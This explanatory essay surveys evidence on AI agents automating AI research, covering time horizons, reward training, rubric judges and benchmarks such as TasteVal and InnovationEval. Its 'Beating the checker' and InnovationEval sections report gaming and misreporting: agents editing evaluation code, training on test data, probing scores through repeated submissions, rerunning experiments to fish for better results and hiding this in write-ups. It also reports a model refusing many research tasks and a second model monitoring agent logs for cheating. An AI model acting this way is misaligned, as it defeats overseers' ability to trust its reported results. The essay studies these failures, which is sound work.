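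A comparison with more maintainers had a similar result. According to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), they rejected half of the AI-written patches that had passed SWE-bench's automatic tests, because of poor code quality or broken conventions. The rejection rate overstates how much of the work was useless, since the agents had no chance to respond to a reviewer, as a human contributor would. The patches also came from models that are now at least a year old.

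Even a modest rejection rate can shorten a time horizon a lot, because an agent's success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer. If reviewers rejected three of every eight solutions that pass the tests, whatever the task's length, an agent would have to pass the tests 80% of the time to satisfy reviewers half the time. GPT-5's 50% horizon would then drop from 2 hours 17 minutes to 25 minutes, which is its 80% horizon when only tests count. If reviewers rejected more than half of the passing solutions, GPT-5 would have no 50% horizon, because even perfect test results on the shortest tasks wouldn't be enough. Stricter standards alone could therefore produce a tenfold gap between clean and messy work, and some of that gap would disappear if models learned to follow a project's conventions.

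Kwa also points out that any task a program can grade can become training material. METR would have to write graded tasks more realistic than the companies' own training environments to keep its tests from overestimating what models can do elsewhere, which is hard. This is also a reason to expect AI to improve faster at tasks a program can grade than at other tasks. Epoch AI looked for acceleration in AI capabilities and found it mostly in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. It warned that progress on other kinds of work might not have sped up as much.

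Some of METR's November tasks need human scoring. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), none of the evaluations that models designed was useful to METR's staff, but Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year earlier were clearly below it. So models are improving at this too, but there are too few tasks of this kind to calculate a reliable doubling time.

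### Does an agent fail at a constant rate?

A horizon at 50% success is of limited use to a researcher who needs an answer to be right. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple way to work out the horizon at any other success rate, in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). In Ord's model, an agent has the same chance of a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, counted in human working time. Success then declines like a radioactive material:

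*p* = 2<sup>−*t*/*h*</sup>

where *h* is the 50% horizon. A task twice as long as *h* has a 25% chance of success. For 80% success, *t* must be *h* × log<sub>2</sub>(1/0.8), or 0.32*h*, so the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% one. For 99% success the fraction is about one seventieth. An agent with a horizon of 40 hours would be that reliable only on tasks of about 35 minutes, and at one doubling every four months it would take two years for the 99% horizon to reach 40 hours.

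METR's measurements show a larger drop than Ord's model predicts:

| Model | 50% horizon | Predicted 80% horizon | Measured 80% horizon | Measured 80% as a share of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1 h 32 min | 30 min | 20 min | 22% |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 44 min | 25 min | 18% |
| Opus 4.6 | 14 h 30 min | 4 h 40 min | 1 h 3 min | 7% |

The figures for Opus 4.6 are METR's first estimates, from February 2026. In March, METR corrected a mistake in its analysis. Even with the later 50% horizon of about 12 hours, the measured 80% horizon is far below the predicted one.

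The most likely reason is that tasks of the same length aren't equally hard for AI. Of the tasks lasting 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Ord's model roughly implies that each attempt at this length is an independent coin toss, but then six successes out of six would have happened on only one task in 64.

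Ord's model can accommodate this if the failure rate varies from task to task. Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half of all tasks and 16 hours on the others. Across all tasks, its 50% horizon is then about three hours and its 80% horizon is about 40 minutes, or 22% as long, the same ratio as for o3. The agent may still fail at a constant rate within each kind of task, but a single half-life no longer describes its performance on both.

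If failures were random slips, a laboratory could run the agent again and keep the attempt that passed. A second try would raise success from 50% to 75%, and a third to 88%. With GPT-5's pattern of failures, a second try would raise it only to about 58%, and no number of tries could raise it above 67%, because a third of the tasks always fail. Those tasks need a more capable model or a person's help. Retrying also works only if someone can tell which attempt succeeded, which is often hard in messy research.

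The widening gap in the table may be partly a statistical artefact. METR's curve has only two parameters for each model, so better results on very long tasks can flatten it and lower the 80% horizon, even if the model hasn't got worse at short tasks. Kwa thinks METR doesn't have enough tasks to estimate the 80% horizon well. Nguyen and Fithian found that predictions improved when all models shared the same *β*, which makes the 80% horizon the same fraction of the 50% horizon for every model, so the gap can't widen. The 80% horizons of o3 and GPT-5 also fall between 2 and 30 minutes, where difficulty hardly rises with length, so a small change in success rate would shift them a lot. METR's data are good evidence against one failure rate for all tasks, but only weak evidence that reliability is falling further behind.

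### How often people step in at OpenAI

According to OpenAI's September report, people stepped in at least once on over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. Agents in METR's tests get no such help, so many of these successes would probably have been failures there. OpenAI also announced in the report that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Both can be true because an agent can get through days of work if someone is there to redirect it.

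A researcher who spends 20 minutes correcting an agent on a six-hour job still saves most of the day. But people may not spend less time overall helping agents that need help less often. Kwa expects that as horizons grow, agents will fail in more complicated ways that take people longer to sort out. If the number of interventions on a project fell from four to two while each went from 10 minutes to 20, people would spend just as long helping.

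OpenAI's second report, in November, allows a rough comparison with METR's horizon. Agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without human help, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). This suggests a 50% horizon of a little under three hours on OpenAI's own work, compared with about 40 hours on METR's tasks. If the same models did both, their horizon was roughly fourteen times shorter on real research, a slightly larger penalty than the tenfold one in the extrapolation. At one doubling every four months, a fourteenfold gap is a delay of about 15 months.

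Averages hide large differences between kinds of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the software that runs trained models. Messiness doesn't explain the gap well, because monitoring a training run often depends on rules of thumb, while programs can test inference code for speed and correct output. The checks may have been short, or the inference code may have required knowledge of OpenAI's systems that the agents lacked.

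The gap is wider at 80% success. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared data from OpenAI and Google with estimates on METR's scale, which were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Faisal gives the internal horizons as 16 minutes for OpenAI, after an adjustment, and 9 minutes for Google. But Naam had to infer the METR figures from the models' scores on a general capabilities index, so errors in that conversion could account for some of the gap.

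Naam also found that from June to October, OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than METR's trend would predict, which matters more for the extrapolation. If that continued, the lag of a year or two on messy research would keep growing. But four months is a short period, and as agents improve, researchers give them harder problems, which can hold down the success rate even while the agents' ability grows quickly. OpenAI could separate the effect of harder tasks from that of slower progress by running each new model on the same set of its researchers' real tasks, with the same people judging the results.

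## Training on checkable rewards

Agents have much longer time horizons on METR's tasks than on OpenAI's internal research. One likely reason is that companies can use reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards to train models on work that a program can score. How much a model can learn this way depends on how much each check costs, how long it takes and how often it is wrong.

### One round of training

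Suppose the task is to fix a bug in a program that comes with tests. A round of training has three steps:

1. The model attempts the task several times, say eight. Its choice of words is partly random, so the attempts differ.
2. A program runs the tests on each attempt and gives a reward of 1 if they pass and 0 if they don't.
3. Training adjusts the model's parameters to make the passing attempts more probable and the failing ones less probable.

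GRPO, a common method for the last step, compares each reward with the average for the group. Leaving out some refinements, it changes the parameters in proportion to

Σ (*r*<sub>*i*</sub> − *r̄*) ∇ log *π*(*y*<sub>*i*</sub>)

where *y*<sub>*i*</sub> is one attempt, *r*<sub>*i*</sub> is its reward, *r̄* is the group's average reward, and *π*(*y*<sub>*i*</sub>) is the probability that the model produces that attempt. The symbol ∇ stands for the direction of change that raises this probability fastest. If two of the eight attempts pass, the average is 0.25. Training then pushes each passing attempt up with a weight of 0.75 and each failing one down with a weight of 0.25.

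The model doesn't need example solutions, but it has to find a solution by itself. If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from them. A model that succeeds 1% of the time will fail all eight attempts in about 92% of groups. Hard tasks therefore need many more attempts, and each one has to be checked.

### What 10,000 GPU-hours can check

A laboratory with 10,000 GPU-hours for checks (a GPU-hour is one AI chip working for an hour) could run 600,000 one-minute code tests or 100 experiments of 100 GPU-hours each. A model that succeeds 1% of the time would have, on average, 6,000 successes to learn from in the tests and one in the experiments.

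Research environments with a fixed score fall between these extremes. *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026) uses a contest called Parameter Golf, in which each run trains a small model for up to ten minutes on eight chips. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026), Si, Yang and colleagues tested a model's ideas with 25-minute runs on eight chips. Each attempt in *PostTrainBench* (2026), the paper behind the benchmark on Clark's list, can take ten hours on one chip.

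| Check | GPU-hours each | Number for 10,000 GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| One-minute code test | 0.017 | 600,000 |
| Parameter Golf run | 1.3 | 7,500 |
| 25-minute run on eight chips | 3.3 | 3,000 |
| PostTrainBench attempt | 10 | 1,000 |
| Larger experiment | 100 | 100 |

Most code tests don't need an AI chip at all, so the real difference in cost is even larger.

The speed of each check also matters, because each round of training starts from the model that the previous round produced. With enough chips to check every attempt in a round at once, the checks for a hundred rounds take less than two hours if each lasts a minute, but more than three months if each lasts a day.

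The checker's accuracy matters most when success is rare. Suppose 1% of attempts solve a task, and the checker passes all of these and 2% of the rest. About two thirds of the rewarded attempts are then wrong. Training makes these more probable too, so the model gets better at producing wrong attempts that pass, which is how reward hacking starts.

### The expected order

Ranking research work by how cheaply, quickly and accurately someone can check it gives an order in which the barriers should fall:

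| Work | How to check it | Typical wait | What a good result can hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing bugs, speeding up code | Run the tests, time the program | Seconds to minutes | Cases the tests don't cover |
| Reproducing papers | Compare with the published numbers | Minutes to hours | A right number from a wrong method |
| Improving a fixed metric | Train a model and score it | Minutes to days | A gain that disappears on other data or at larger scale |
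| Designing experiments | See whether the results settle the question | Days to months | Luck, or a flaw in the design |
| Choosing problems | See whether the work proves useful | Months to years | What the other choices would have achieved |

*AIs being bad at AI research says nothing about acceleration* divides research in a similar way. It lists tasks with clear rewards, such as turning instructions into code, running experiments, finding bugs and spotting anomalies in data. The quality of an idea, by contrast, can be judged only from sparse results long after someone has proposed it. *AutoResearch AI* (2026), a survey of automated research systems, also finds that search, drafting and coding have been easier to automate than validating results and rejecting weak ideas.

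### Results so far

Benchmark scores roughly fit this order. On the benchmarks Clark collected, models did better at fixing bugs and rerunning the code behind published papers than at machine learning contests. The scores don't separate the top two rows of the table, partly because CORE-Bench supplies the original code, and reproducing a paper from its text alone would be harder.

Models have made some of their fastest progress on tasks whose results are easiest to check. Anthropic gives each new model a program that trains a small language model on an ordinary processor, and asks it to make the program run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3x in May 2025. Later models reached 16.5x in November, 30x in February 2026 and 52x in April. Anthropic expects a skilled person to need four to eight hours to reach 4x. According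 to the website Data Science Dojo, the next large model, Mythos 5, reached almost 70x.

The 52x speedup partly reflects how slow the original program was, and Anthropic warns against reading it as a real gain in training speed. A person with several weeks might also get far beyond 4x. Comparing models is more informative, since they all started from the same code. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), models had passed the best human results on many of the company's automated research tasks by September, and it no longer ran those tasks for Mythos 5.1.

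Anthropic's project on weak supervision tested agents on a more open problem. Wen, Qiu and colleagues report in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that two researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and closed 23% of the performance gap, while nine Claude agents worked for five days and closed 97%. The agents read one another's findings, ran their own experiments and could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked. Each training run took less than two hours because the weak and strong models were both small.

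This comparison favors the agents because the people were tuning existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones. The agents could also score their methods as often as they liked, which let them fit the methods to the test data. Still, the best method also worked on mathematics and coding problems that the agents hadn't used to develop it. Another method worked on mathematics but failed on coding.

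Wen and colleagues tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, and it gained only half a point, which was within the noise. They used a method that had closed 78% of the gap, not the one that had closed 97%. They suspect that they drew out the larger model's knowledge badly. One failed trial can't show that such methods never transfer, but it does show that a high score on small models doesn't guarantee a gain on a larger one.

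A later project got better results. Anthropic had Claude look for training methods to reduce ten kinds of unwanted behaviour, such as deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on benchmarks that Claude had not seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Claude Sonnet 5 then spent 60 hours working on an early version of the stronger Opus 4.8, which had not yet had most of its usual alignment training. Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap to a perfect safety score, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. However, Anthropic still defined success by benchmarks and didn't test whether the improvement would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

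On PostTrainBench, agents still do worse than company researchers, whose models average 51%. In a November comparison in *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (Gao, Yu and colleagues, 2026), DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 36.4%, ahead of GLM-5.2 at 29.5% and GPT-5.5 at 27.8%. *TrainExplorer* (2026) reports that a newer OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 36.5% on one of the four base models, compared with 44.8% for the company-trained version. The agent did better than the company at teaching the small model to call software functions (93.5% against 84%), but much worse at open-ended chat (13.6% against 49.2%). The companies also had far more than the agents' ten hours and one chip, so the remaining gap isn't due to skill alone.

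Gao and colleagues also showed that models can learn this kind of work. They turned published research into 281 automatically scored training tasks, dropping those too easy or too hard to give a useful signal. Stronger models then attempted the tasks. The team kept 324 sessions that followed good practice and measurably improved the model being trained, then trained a 35-billion-parameter model to imitate them. Its PostTrainBench score rose from 13.1% to 30%, slightly above GPT-5.5's. A few hundred good examples can therefore teach a weaker model much of stronger models' skill at improving a fixed metric, but imitation doesn't show it how to surpass those models.

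The clearest evidence of a gap is METR's assessment of Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic published in its system card. The model did much better than its predecessors on a low-budget version of the NanoGPT speedrun, but remained below expert level on an open-ended research report and on judging conceptual arguments. METR thought Anthropic might have trained the model on tasks like the speedrun, and suspected that much real AI research provides sparser and more expensive feedback than evaluations do.

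Checkability isn't the only possible explanation for this order. Work that is easy to check also tends to be shorter, and the internet contains more examples of it. A comparison of two standards on the same tasks avoids most of this problem. Ehrenberg (2026), in *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench*, reports how often models solved software tasks, and how often their solutions also met standards of good design:

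| Model | Solved | Solved with good design |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 56.8% | 15.9% |
| Fable 5 | 46.5% | 29.1% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39.8% | 25.0% |
| Sonnet 5 | 39.5% | 17.4% |

A stricter standard would lower every score, but it wouldn't by itself move GPT-5.5 from first place to last. So producing a working solution and designing it well seem to be partly separate skills, at least as this benchmark defines good design. A company that rewarded only passing tests could improve the first without the second.

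### Rubrics and learned judges

Companies can try to extend the same training to work that no simple program can score. One way is to write a rubric, a list of criteria that a language model marks one by one. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) applied this to research plans. A copy of the model from before training graded the plans, so the method needed no stronger model as a judge. People checked the result in a study.

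The question given to the model must not reveal the rubric's criteria. In the made-up project about putting the hardest mathematics problems last, a good criterion might be that the plan keeps the same set of problems in both training runs. If the question already mentions this, a model can earn the reward by repeating it. *PaperGym* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reduced such leaks by taking the question from a paper's goal and background, and the criteria from its method and experiments. Leakage fell to 3.7%, compared with 11.9% to 34.1% in earlier datasets. With the same training recipe, models trained on the new data won 58.1% of three-way comparisons, compared with 28.2% for models trained on an existing dataset.

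That is an improvement in writing plans, but grading the plans didn't require running them. The criteria also come from what the original researchers did, so a better experiment that they never considered could score badly.

A rubric is more trustworthy when it describes a fact. In CoBench, an internal Anthropic test, a model receives an old snapshot of the company's code, logs and messages and has to identify the cause of a problem that engineers later solved. The grader compares the model's answer with the cause the engineers found. Anthropic uses CoBench as a test, but a company could build training tasks the same way from its own history.

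Another approach is to train a model to predict the result of an experiment. *MLE-World* (2026) describes a small model that reads a machine learning program and predicts its output, including crashes and final scores. An agent uses the confident predictions and runs the program only when confidence is low. This raised average performance by up to 22.1% with fewer real runs. If such a predictor could replace nine in ten of the 100-GPU-hour experiments, the 10,000 GPU-hours would cover about 1,000 ideas instead of 100.

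A search for high scores also finds ideas that the judge overrates. Suppose that the quality of ideas and the judge's errors both follow bell curves of the same width. An idea that scores two points above average is then expected to be only one point better than average, and the other point is error. As an agent tries more ideas, the best score tends to rise, and so does the error in that score.

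### Rewards from real experiments

Running the experiment avoids a judge's errors but takes much more compute. Si and colleagues had a model propose ideas for training a small language model, and other software wrote the code and ran it. Each round tested 128 ideas on 1,024 GPUs for 25 minutes, or about 430 GPU-hours if every run finished. At that rate, 10,000 GPU-hours would cover 23 of the 68 rounds of training.

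The average reward rose from 0.194 to 0.246, but the best idea in each round did not improve. Versions of two simple changes made up 51 of the 128 ideas at the start and 119 by the end. The first replaced one standard normalisation method with another, and the second averaged copies of the model saved during training.

The scoring helps explain why. An idea that ran received a reward of 1 divided by the model's final loss, a measure of its errors, and one that crashed received nothing. The unmodified program had a loss of 3.255, which gave a reward of 0.307. The best idea Si and colleagues found by any method had a loss of 3.141, which gave 0.318. An idea that good would have to run more than 96% of the time to earn a higher average reward than a change that always ran but didn't reduce the loss. Complicated ideas crashed more often, so the training favoured simple ones. Much of the rise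 in the average reward may just have come from fewer crashes.

A different reward, such as one that counts only improvements over the original program, could reduce this problem. But most ideas would then receive a reward of zero, and the model would again have too few successes to learn from. Si and colleagues briefly tried rewarding longer reasoning and penalising similar ideas, and saw no clear gains.

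Searching worked better than training. The team showed stronger models the results of earlier rounds and asked them for both variations on the best ideas and new ones. Within ten rounds, this raised a small model's mathematics score from 48% to 69.4%, just above the 68.8% achieved by the best student in a Stanford course with the same problem. On the language-modelling task, it cut training time from 35.9 minutes to 19.7, compared with a human record of 2.1. A search can keep one excellent idea and ignore the failures, but it doesn't make the model any better at proposing ideas.

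Wen and colleagues saw a similar loss of variety without any training. Agents that chose their own directions soon settled on the same few, such as having a model learn from its own answers. Giving each agent a different vague direction prevented this and led to better results, so some of the variety the experiment needed came from outside the agents.

### Beating the checker

All these methods create an incentive to cheat. On PostTrainBench, agents sometimes trained on the test questions or downloaded a model that a company had already improved. While Si and colleagues were building their system, models repeatedly changed the program so that it had access to the words it was supposed to predict. The team then locked the evaluation code so that models couldn't change it.

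The agents in the weak-supervision project found subtler methods. Sometimes they changed a single answer, resubmitted, and saw from the score which version was right. On mathematics problems, they noticed that the most common answer was often correct, so they could do well without using the weak supervisor. That shortcut also worked on the separate, harder test problems, so an ordinary check on unfamiliar data wouldn't have exposed it. Wen and colleagues had predicted none of these tricks. Limiting submissions stopped the tricks only when agents were allowed about ten in hundreds of hours, which would have made the research impractical.

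In Anthropic's later project, a second model reviewed roughly 1,600 records of the agents' work and found attempted cheating in 39. The company thinks it caught most cases because the agents still tend to reveal plans to cheat in their reasoning, but it cautions that future models might not. Each safeguard also adds work to each check, which moves the training away from one-minute code tests and closer to supervised research.

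### What transfer would look like

If models could learn experimental design and choice of problems by practising on checkable tasks, companies wouldn't need a perfect way to score either skill. The results so far mostly show near transfer, from one set of tasks to similar ones. The model that Gao and colleagues trained got better at PostTrainBench after practising on other tasks of the same kind. Far transfer would mean that it also got better at deciding which of ten training projects should get the chips, without ever being rewarded for such decisions.

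To test this, a laboratory could give two copies of a model equal amounts of extra training, one on checkable research tasks and the other on unrelated work such as mathematics. Both copies would then choose among research proposals that the laboratory had already tried but never published, without seeing the outcomes. If the research-trained copy chose better, some judgment would have transferred from its training. If it only carried out the chosen projects faster, the training would have improved only its execution.

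METR's findings on Mythos 5.1 can't show which of these possibilities is right. The training that improved a model's speedrun results may also have made it much better than its predecessor at open-ended work, even if it is still below expert level. Distinguishing the possibilities requires checking whether the weaker skills improve along with the stronger ones over several models.

Automated research may also make more of the work checkable. Agents log the failed runs and abandoned ideas that researchers usually leave out of their papers, and Wen and colleagues suggest training future agents on these logs. A laboratory could hide each result, ask a model to predict it, and check the answer immediately with little extra work, because the experiment has already been run.

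## Tests of research judgment

Research judgment can be tested in ways other than predicting hidden results, and two such tests gave results in October 2026. In one, the best model chose experiments more efficiently than human experts. In the other, agents with 75 times as much chip time achieved at most 15% of the improvement from a single human-written paper. These results can both be right because the tests differ in what the model has to decide, what counts as success, and how long the people in the comparison had to work.

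### Choosing experiments for a given problem

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) separates judgment from coding skill by splitting the work between two agents. The model under test reads a research problem, chooses an experiment and describes it in words. A second agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it on one H100 (an Nvidia AI chip) and reports the result. The model under test then decides what to try next, and continues until it has used 40 hours of chip time or 120 hours have passed. It can see its score on one set of data, but its final score comes from a second set that it never sees.

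The eight tasks are secret so that no model can learn the answers in training. Jaffe and Sherburn published one similar task that they left out of the test. In that task, the model has to choose 500 million tokens of training text from a pool of about 5 billion in nine languages, so that a small language model trained on them makes the fewest errors.

Twenty-four experts, at least two per task, did the same work under the same limits and gave their instructions to the same coding agent. They couldn't use AI to design experiments or interpret results. For each task, the best expert attempt became the standard.

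The TasteVal multiplier compares how much chip time the expert and the model need to reach the same score. (Jaffe and Sherburn call it the compute multiplier, but AI companies also use that term for gains from better algorithms.) Two runs rarely finish with equal scores, so the comparison uses the lower of the two final scores:

multiplier = expert's hours to reach that score / model's hours to reach that score

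The run with the lower final score counts as taking all 40 hours to reach that score. Suppose a weak starting solution scores 0 and the expert finishes at 1. If the model reaches 1 after 20 hours and finishes at 1.5, its multiplier is 40/20, or 2. If the model finishes at 0.6, which the expert passed after 10 hours, its multiplier is 10/40, or 0.25.

This direct comparison works badly when one side is far ahead. Once a model has passed the expert's best score, for example, further improvement doesn't change the ratio. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore compared the newest models with Opus 5.0 and the oldest with GPT-4, then converted the results into expert units.

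Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. That is equivalent to doing an expert's 40 hours of work in about 17. Fable 5.1 (1.7) and GPT-6 Astra (1.6) also did better than the experts on average, but their intervals include 1. An Opus 5.5 run cost $282 on average, while an expert's cost $9,123, most of which was pay.

The comparison puts the models at a disadvantage by setting their average run against the best expert attempt. The experts were also at a disadvantage because they worked without AI, which many researchers now use for this kind of work.

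Experts remained better at deciding whether a result meant anything. The strongest experts began by measuring how much scores varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed.

### Why efficiency grew faster than final scores

Since December 2025, the best models' multiplier has doubled every 3.0 months (95% interval 1.7 to 5.0), compared with every 14 months before. Final scores have doubled every 14.6 months since 2023, with no significant acceleration.

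These trends are compatible because extra chip time brings smaller and smaller gains. Between GPT-5.2 and Opus 5.5, the multiplier rose about eightfold (three doublings), from 0.28 to 2.3, while the average final score rose from 0.70 to 1.14. If each doubling of efficiency added 0.15 to the final score, three doublings would raise it from 0.70 to 1.15, very close to the observed score.

Which trend matters depends on what a laboratory does with the gain. It can use the same chip time on the same problem and get a somewhat better result, or it can stop at the result it would have had before, save more than half the time, and start on another problem. The saving comes from a shorter sequence of experiments on one chip, so it also bears on the limit that waiting time imposes. Jaffe and Sherburn did not measure how well models use many chips at once.

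The fast trend is based on less than a year of releases, and Jaffe and Sherburn trust it more than any one model's multiplier. It was stable when they changed the calculation method or left out the two newest models. Forecasts that use the trend depend on it applying to research inside AI companies, which is harder to establish.

Jaffe and Sherburn chose tasks with quick, clear feedback. Scoring usually takes less than ten minutes and has little random error. Opus 5.5 proposed about 24 experiments per run, so it got new results every 1.7 hours of chip time on average. To see how much this feedback helped, they made versions of four tasks in which they told the model that a score existed but not how to calculate it, and never showed it its score. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and Opus 4.5's from 0.14 to 0.057.

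With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The experts could also see the score throughout, so the lower figures understate how well the models would compare with people who couldn't. But the older and newer models lost a similar proportion, which fits a fixed penalty for messy work better than a growing one. At the recent rate of progress, models would make up for a halving in about three months.

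Forty hours on one chip was also enough to do well on TasteVal's tasks without new ideas. A model sorted 540 final solutions by originality. It found tuned versions of known recipes, new combinations of known parts, and some solutions that changed a known part, but none with a part that was new to the literature. Of the experts' solutions, 20% were tuned versions, 72% were new combinations and 8% changed a known part. Because the experts didn't invent any parts either, TasteVal can't show whether people are better than models at inventing methods.

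The same runs provided data to test how well models predict results. Models read the description of an experiment and the earlier results from its run, then predicted its score. Repeating the last score gave an average error of 0.61 on the scale Jaffe and Sherburn used. Even a perfect predictor would have an error of at least 0.21, because identical experiments give slightly different results. The best models have closed about half of the gap between these two errors. Prediction is improving slowly, and on the current trend models would not close 90% of the gap until October 2030.

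### Inventing a method

Epoch AI's InnovationEval tests whether models can invent a new method, which TasteVal didn't require. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe giving Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 GPU-hours each to develop a new way to train a model further after its main training run. The agents had no internet access and had to improve on a strong existing method. Epoch AI compared their gains with those of Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent technique in which a model teaches itself from its own mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper.

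Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but it made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared scores after similar training time and counted only the part of the method that followed the rules, the figure fell to 15%. Even that part seemed to come from methods Sol already knew. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement.

Both agents made their results look better than they were. They repeated almost identical training runs until random variation produced a higher score, and their own records show they knew this would be misleading. Fable 5 described some of its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned them only briefly, and Sol's left them out. Both write-ups also overstated how new their methods were. A laboratory using such agents would have to check every result.

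Epoch AI then tested two models released later, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, which both showed signs of having learned the SDPO paper in training. Astra got the highest score of any model by partly rebuilding SDPO without acknowledging it, but still scored below the original. Fable 5.1 began to implement SDPO but abandoned it after several experiments with negative results. Fable 5 also scored below the original when it had the paper's text.

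So a shortage of ideas explains only part of the failure. These agents also had trouble making a known idea work. Fable 5.1's decision to give up is especially informative because the idea had already worked for the people who published it. If the idea had been untested, we wouldn't know whether it was any good.

The result concerns a single invention, and researchers mostly publish the ideas that worked. A skilled person with the same instructions and 3,000 GPU-hours might not have matched SDPO either. Fable 5's result may also be too low because Anthropic deliberately limited that model's abilities in frontier AI research. The model refused so many TasteVal tasks that Jaffe and Sherburn left it out.

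### From an open question to a finished paper

InnovationEval still gave agents a number to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues gave them a research question instead. For two unpublished papers, they asked each paper's authors to write down the main question it addressed. An agent then tried to answer the question and write its own paper, which the original authors graded as they would a submission to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The agents couldn't look up the findings because the original papers weren't public. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation.

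One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when the input to a model for tabular data no longer resembles the data it was built to handle. The agents ran on Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model usage, and chips for experiments.

They did all the engineering without help, including repairing crashed machines and running hundreds of experiments. The authors thought the first hypotheses were sensible and similar to their own early ideas. But they rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. Five failures recurred:

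- The agents misjudged what a publishable answer requires. They based broad conclusions on small, artificial or hand-picked data.
- They responded to criticism without creativity. AI reviewers rejected draft after draft, and the agents mostly added caveats or narrowed their claims.
- They didn't start again when an approach failed. The agent working on tables ruled out six approaches in its first fourteen hours, then spent the remaining days on a paper arguing that nothing of the kind could work.
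- They managed time and money badly. The agent working on personas planned about 42 hours of exploration and stopped after five. Neither agent spent half of its model budget.
- They lost track of instructions. Both papers ran past the nine-page limit, and one agent never used the paid review it had been told to get.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the question about tables with GPT-5.6 Sol, using OpenAI's own agent software, and saw most of the same problems. The agent used up its whole model budget in just over two days, mostly on trying hypotheses, and had little left to test the best one properly. The repeat makes it less likely that the failures came from one model or from the first setup, where a software bug had forced the agents to restart several times.

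Two papers are a very small sample, however. The reviewers knew that AI had written them, and may have preferred their own approach after spending months on their own answers. But their main complaints are unlikely to be pure prejudice, because the agents' AI reviewers had raised many of the same ones. The agents also had to hand in a paper whatever happened, which may have pushed them towards writing up negative results.

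A larger study, *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), gave agents even more freedom by letting them choose their own problems. Three agents each made three attempts per field, across 13 fields of computer science. None of the 117 resulting papers was good enough for a leading conference.

The papers looked better than they were. An AI reviewer that saw only the text gave those by Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, an average of 5.45 out of 10. It gave human submissions to another leading conference, ICLR, 5.42. Scores fell when reviewers could also inspect the code and results. Zhang and colleagues then checked every paper and found very different weaknesses in the three agents:

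| Agent | Paper didn't match the code or results | Experiments too limited |
|---|---|---|
| Codex (GPT-5.4) | 5% | 41% |
| Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | 31% | 26% |
| Kimi Code (K2.5) | 77% | 82% |

Codex avoided false claims partly by attempting less. It planned about six experiments per paper, and often described the work as a pilot study.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether faster chips would help. They had Codex repeat its work in the eight fields that need GPUs, using H100s instead of older A6000s. The results did not improve consistently, and the average review score fell from 4.51 to 4.26. They concluded that the bottleneck was poor experimental design rather than compute.

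That is probably right for this agent, since an agent that plans a small pilot study will run the same study on a faster chip. But it is weak evidence about researchers who have more good experiments than they can run, as some at leading AI companies report. Compute may become a tighter limit for agents only after they learn to use what they have. The study also spent only about $9 per paper, so its agents put far less work into each question than those in the shadow evaluations.

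### One decision at a time

A failed paper contains hundreds of decisions, and it can be hard to tell which of them ruined it. Anthropic instead tested models on single decisions, using 129 moments from real sessions between January and March 2026 where a researcher investigating an open-ended problem with Claude had taken a wrong turn. Each model saw the work up to that point and proposed a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model's proposal or the researcher's choice was better. Opus 4.5 beat the researchers' choices 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview 64%.

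Because the researcher had erred in all 129 cases, 51% doesn't mean that Opus 4.5 was as good as the researchers. Anthropic also tried 127 moments where the researcher had chosen well, and there the models' proposals won only about 20% of the time. Together, the two figures give a rough idea of how a model would do on ordinary decisions. If researchers took a wrong turn in a share *q* of all decisions, the model's proposal would be the better one in

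0.64*q* + 0.20(1 − *q*)

of them. This reaches one half only when *q* is about 0.68. So the model would win most decisions only if researchers went wrong more than two thirds of the time. The estimate is somewhat unfair to the model, because a proposal that merely equals a good choice doesn't win.

The rise from 51% to 64% is better evidence, since both models were tested on the same moments. It suggests that newer models are better at avoiding mistakes that people make. However, nobody carried out the models' proposals. The judge knew how the researcher's choice had turned out but had to imagine how the alternative would have, and a plausible proposal can fail for reasons that appear only when someone tries it. TasteVal avoids this problem by running every experiment the model chooses.

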